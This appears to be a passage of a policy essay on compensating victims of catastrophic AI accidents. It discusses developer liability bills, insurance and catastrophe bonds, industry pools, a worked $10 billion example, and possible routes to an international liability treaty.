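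State regulators in the United States have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, which describes these exclusions as regulation "by withdrawal". They mostly affect businesses that use AI. Legally requiring AI developers to carry insurance might create a market for it, but it might also leave them unable to find an insurer, as the 1984 draft on chemical cargoes would have left shippers.

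The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026) is a model bill for American states from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI. It gives developers none of the protection that nuclear suppliers obtained. The bill applies to general-purpose models from developers that have used more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) in a training run. It covers four kinds of harm: at least 100 deaths, serious injury or illness to at least 500 people, significant disruption of critical infrastructure, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

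Developers would be strictly liable for such harm, without a cap. If several frontier developers contributed to the model, a victim could recover the whole loss from any of them. The bill exempts businesses that merely use or resell a model, but only from claims under the bill itself, so a hospital that used a model carelessly could still face an ordinary negligence claim.

The bill doesn't require insurance, so victims could recover only what the developers in that chain could pay. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, would have the rest of the industry cover the shortfall. Each company would pay in proportion to how risky it was, which regulators could estimate from its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. Friedman models this on the American state funds that take over when an insurer fails. The scheme is also national, but it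 works much like a treaty's compensation fund.

### Compensation across borders

In *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, Tran (2026) looks for international models in nuclear power, financial rescues and vaccines. During the COVID-19 pandemic, manufacturers risked lawsuits in many countries over vaccines they had developed very quickly. Covax, the international vaccine-sharing scheme, worked with UN agencies to compensate people for vaccine injuries without requiring proof of fault. The programmes covered conflict zones and countries with weak courts.

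Tran finds no-fault compensation for AI easier to defend than public funding for it. Governments backed the vaccine schemes because vaccination protected the public. But private companies develop most AI for profit, and a publicly funded scheme could leave taxpayers to cover the losses.

Channelling liability to a single party is harder still. A nuclear operator is large and easy to identify. But if a company in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on an open American model and the chatbot gives patients dangerous advice, the company may be too small to pay, and the American developer's responsibility is legally unsettled. Tran calls choosing a single liable party "arguably bordering on the practically infeasible". Governments would also have to agree on what counts as an AI incident. High insurance minimums could exclude poorer countries, and rivalry between the United States and China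 would make any agreement harder. Tran therefore proposes no specific design.

This objection is strongest for small applications like the chatbot. For catastrophes caused by frontier models, Trout and the Future of Life Institute would both make the developer liable, and few companies train such models. A treaty limited to these catastrophes could also make the developer liable, but it would not help the chatbot's patients.

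Governments could instead agree on principles first. Villalobos and Maas, in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, examine a framework convention for AI, which would set out general duties and leave the details to later treaties called protocols. They prefer a hybrid, with detailed rules wherever governments already agree and a list of protocols that members must negotiate, perhaps by fixed dates. They suggest that the convention could cover subjects such as prohibited uses, safety standards and emergency responses. They don't include compensation, but governments could add it.

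### A $10 billion accident

For example, an AI agent might corrupt the records of hospitals, banks and ports in several countries, causing $10 billion of harm. Under a treaty that limited compensation to $5 billion, the responsible developer's insurer might pay the first $1 billion. A pool of ten developers, including the responsible one, might then pay the next $4 billion, or $400 million each. Victims or their governments would bear the remaining $5 billion.

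Even the first $1 billion could be hard to insure today. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a defined disaster happens. It estimates that five leading developers could together support $350 million to $500 million of cover at first, and perhaps $3 billion to $5 billion within some years.

The table shows who would bear the cost of the same $10 billion of harm under other rules. In the rows without a cap, the pool pays only what the responsible developer cannot pay.

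| Situation ($ billion) | Insurer | Developer's further payment | Pool | Victims or states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capped liability, as in the example | 1 | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| No cap, and the developer can pay everything | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| No cap, but the developer has only $2 billion beyond its pool share | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| The developer has no insurance or money and is outside the pool | 0 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
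| Victims cannot prove the cause, or the treaty excludes the activity | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

**Caps.** A cap protects a rich developer at the victims' expense. The largest developers could probably pay the other $9 billion, and a limit of $200 billion would never have come into play. A treaty could cap the insurance and the pool but leave the developer liable for the rest, though developers would then gain much less from the treaty. As a compromise, it could cap liability only for developers that meet strict safety standards. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a cap as a possible incentive of this kind.

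In the first row, the responsible developer and its insurer together pay $1.4 billion and its nine competitors pay $3.6 billion, which could reward carelessness. Friedman would normally make the responsible company exhaust its own money first, and suggests that any earlier help could be a loan. He also argues that companies would watch one another more closely if they had to pay for one another's accidents. Setting shares by risk would also discourage carelessness. A company with 30% of the industry's estimated risk would owe $1.2 billion of the pool's $4 billion, instead of $400 million.

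Which countries joined would matter as much as the formula. If three of the ten developers were in countries that had not joined, the other seven would have to pay about $571 million each to raise the same amount. If their shares stayed at $400 million, the pool would shrink to $2.8 billion and victims would bear $6.2 billion in losses. Developers in member countries could then complain, as chemical importers could before the HNS Convention, that their competitors paid nothing.

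Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can run and alter the model. The Future of Life Institute's bill would make the developer liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes that the model, or any model derived from it, causes within five years. The bill would usually exempt a small company that removed the safeguards, so the original developer would bear the loss. If that developer had closed or had few assets, victims would get little or nothing unless a pool compensated them.

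An AI fund could pay in such cases, as the oil fund does when a tanker's owner is insolvent. It could charge for each large training run and collect the money before the developer published the weights. Computing power is relatively easy to measure because it depends on scarce hardware, but governments would first have to agree on a threshold for the charge. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) found proposals for safety treaties with thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations. The lowest is a hundred-thousandth of the threshold in the model bill. Any threshold would also need frequent revision, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power.

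**Proof of causation.** Even under strict liability, the hospitals, banks and ports would have to prove that a particular model had caused the damage. The developer usually holds most of the evidence. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that "victims can't prove what they can't see". Under its bill, victims would not have to prove negligence or a defect, but they would still have to prove causation. A treaty could require developers to record what their agents do and disclose those records after an accident, and could require courts to presume causation if the records were missing. Those rules would not help if criminals had run an open-weight model on their own computers.

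The pool could instead pay automatically. AI Frontiers compares three triggers for its bonds. A court judgment is accurate but slow. A measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, allows faster payment but may be a poor sign of actual damage. The third trigger is based on total AI losses across the industry, so nobody would have to identify the responsible developer, but careful companies would share the cost of careless companies' mistakes. A treaty could combine these approaches by having the pool pay victims first and letting it sue the responsible developer afterwards.

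An AI liability treaty would probably not cover damage caused by military AI systems. Governments already make similar exemptions in much weaker rules. The Council of Europe's AI convention makes exceptions for national security and defence. The FRONTIER Act, a draft bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), excludes the "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from its definition of catastrophic risk, as does a bill before the Illinois General Assembly. These bills concern safety duties, and a liability treaty could follow a different rule, but the nuclear ships convention covered warships and never entered into force.

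Excluding military models would be harder than excluding warships, because an army and a bank can use the same model. The exclusion would have to depend on who was using the model and why. Victims would need this information to tell whether the treaty applied, but governments may refuse to disclose it.

### When developers or customers need legal certainty

AI developers, unlike the early reactor suppliers, have not asked for a treaty, and those that want clearer rules have mainly turned to American lawmakers. In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework that would build on existing and proposed state laws (Khan, 2026). American law can take account of foreign rules without a treaty. For example, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill OpenAI supports, would treat a developer as meeting its publication requirements if the developer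 agreed to follow EU safety rules.

Customers may need certainty sooner than developers do. CSIS warns that businesses will treat AI as effectively prohibited if they cannot insure its use. But it proposes American measures, including federal money for catastrophic losses above what private insurers can cover. Those measures would reassure an American hospital, whose suppliers are mostly American too.

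A national cap on liability does not bind courts in other countries. Suppose Congress capped developers' liability at $5 billion and a European court then ordered an American developer to pay $10 billion. The American cap would not protect the developer in Europe, where it has offices, customers and income. The developer would therefore have a reason to want one limit that applied in both places, as reactor suppliers did.

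A treaty would look more likely if a large developer withdrew a model from a major market, cited liability as the reason, and asked governments for common international rules. Withdrawal alone would be weaker evidence, because companies also threaten to leave in order to weaken national laws. The parallel with nuclear power and tankers would be much closer if several developers asked for a treaty and agreed to pay into a fund.

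### When a large market suffers a large loss

No government is known to have faced costs from an AI accident comparable to Britain's from the *Torrey Canyon* spill. Whether such a loss would lead to a treaty also depends on which country suffers it. If it is the United States, Congress can impose rules on most leading developers without a treaty, as it did on tanker owners after the *Exxon Valdez* spill.

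The European Union is a more likely sponsor because it is a large market, but it depends heavily on foreign developers. It could require every developer that sells frontier models in Europe to prove it has insurance, including for accidents with models it uses only internally. Villalobos and Maas suggest making market access depend on a treaty's safety standards, and a liability treaty could similarly make access depend on insurance.

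Such a rule could make a treaty less necessary, because the EU could enforce it alone. A treaty would help most where the EU could not enforce the rule against the developer by itself, for instance if a company with no European business had published the model's weights. The EU would then need help from the developer's home country.

This route would look much more likely if a government or the EU publicly billed a foreign developer hundreds of millions of dollars for an AI accident and failed to collect. An insurance requirement for foreign developers would be another sign, particularly if other large markets copied it, because a common certificate would then save developers money in meeting several sets of rules. A loss in a country with a small market would probably not have this effect, as Indonesia found after the Montara spill.

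### When liability joins a security agreement

States accepted liability for space objects as part of a security settlement. AI has no equivalent settlement, but researchers have described what one might contain. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would require outside audits for the largest training runs, covering the models, their security and the developer's management. An international network of government AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

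A government that supervised training this way would find it harder to treat an accident as a private company's problem. It might agree to pay foreign victims and recover the money from the developer, as Britain does with satellite companies. In the $10 billion example, the developer's home state could cover the $5 billion that victims and other governments now bear. The United States would be promising to pay for accidents by several of the world's leading developers, so it would presumably want something in return, such as China's acceptance of the same audits.

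Negotiators who choose a framework convention may want to leave liability to a later protocol, an approach with a poor record. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste did this, and its liability protocol is still not in force. Protocols on other subjects have often been slow too. Villalobos and Maas calculate that the Kyoto Protocol took effect eleven years after the UN climate convention, and the Cartagena Protocol ten years after the Convention on Biological Diversity. Delay is not inevitable, however, since the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer took effect only four months after its parent convention.

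A draft security agreement with an article on compensation in its main text would be strong evidence for this route. A promise to discuss liability later would be much weaker evidence, even with a deadline, because the members of the Cartagena Protocol set one and missed it.

### When a few states ratify together

When four governments ratified the HNS Convention together, they had a finished text, a list of covered cargoes and years of work on how to report those cargoes. None of these exists for an AI liability treaty, so governments would first have to negotiate a text.

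If the treaty needed only a few ratifications to enter into force, five or ten states could start without the United States or China. They could agree on strict liability for developers, compulsory insurance and the enforcement of one another's judgments. Their citizens could then sue in their own courts without having to prove fault. But if the developer had no assets in any member state, they might still collect little.

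The pool would be the hardest part. If the members' developers could raise only a tenth of the sum in the example, the pool would hold $400 million. An AI fund could instead charge large business customers, much as the oil fund charges importers, so that countries without frontier developers could finance one. Customers such as hospitals and banks might reasonably object to paying for developers' mistakes.

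Villalobos and Maas also fear that small groups of countries could create rival systems, one treaty for the United States and its allies and another for developing countries that felt excluded, perhaps led by China. A victim in one system might have no claim against a developer in the other, as once happened with the two nuclear conventions.

The clearest sign that a treaty was coming would be a published draft with a low threshold for entry into force, together with a commitment by several governments to ratify on the same date. Early meetings would give little indication of whether or when a treaty would follow, since even the HNS group took years to ratify a finished text.

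### Doing without a treaty

National law can provide much of what a treaty would, and sooner. The Future of Life Institute's bill would apply if the model was available in the state that passed it, even if the harm happened elsewhere. Read literally, it would let the foreign victims of the $10 billion accident sue an American developer under strict liability with no cap. They could recover more under that one state's law than under a treaty with a $5 billion limit. However, the bill is only a proposal, and judges might decline to apply a state law to damage abroad. The bill also would not help a Kenyan clinic that lost its records in a smaller accident.

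Governments could separately make it easier to enforce foreign judgments. The Hague Judgments Convention of 2019 does this for many civil cases among its members, which include the EU and Britain. The United States has signed the convention but, as far as the public record shows, not ratified it. The convention's rule on accidents covers only death, physical injury and damage to tangible property, and only if the act that directly caused the harm took place in the country whose court gave the judgment. If a victim won a case at home over data erased by a model that the developer ran in California, the victim could probably not rely on that rule to enforce the judgment. A broader agreement on judgments would help, but it would not create a fund or require insurance.

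An industry agreement could create the fund. Ten developers could sign a contract now to contribute $400 million each after a catastrophe, as tanker owners and oil companies set up their own schemes before the treaties took effect. Friedman notes that large American law firms already insure one another even though they compete for clients. He would include an exemption from competition law in the statute so that AI companies could agree on common safety practices.

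Developers have little reason to make such a promise unless they expect something worse without it. They could also write the conditions to suit themselves, as the seed companies did when they required unusually strong proof of damage. The companies most likely to cause an accident, or least able to pay for one, could stay out.

The case for a treaty is therefore strongest where the developer cannot pay, or where the victim has no realistic claim in either their own courts or the developer's. For losses like those of 2026, caused by rich companies in countries with working courts, national law is quicker and probably sufficient. Governments could improve national law now without making a treaty harder to reach. Requiring developers to report incidents, keep records and hold insurance would give negotiators the loss figures and the insurance market they lack today.
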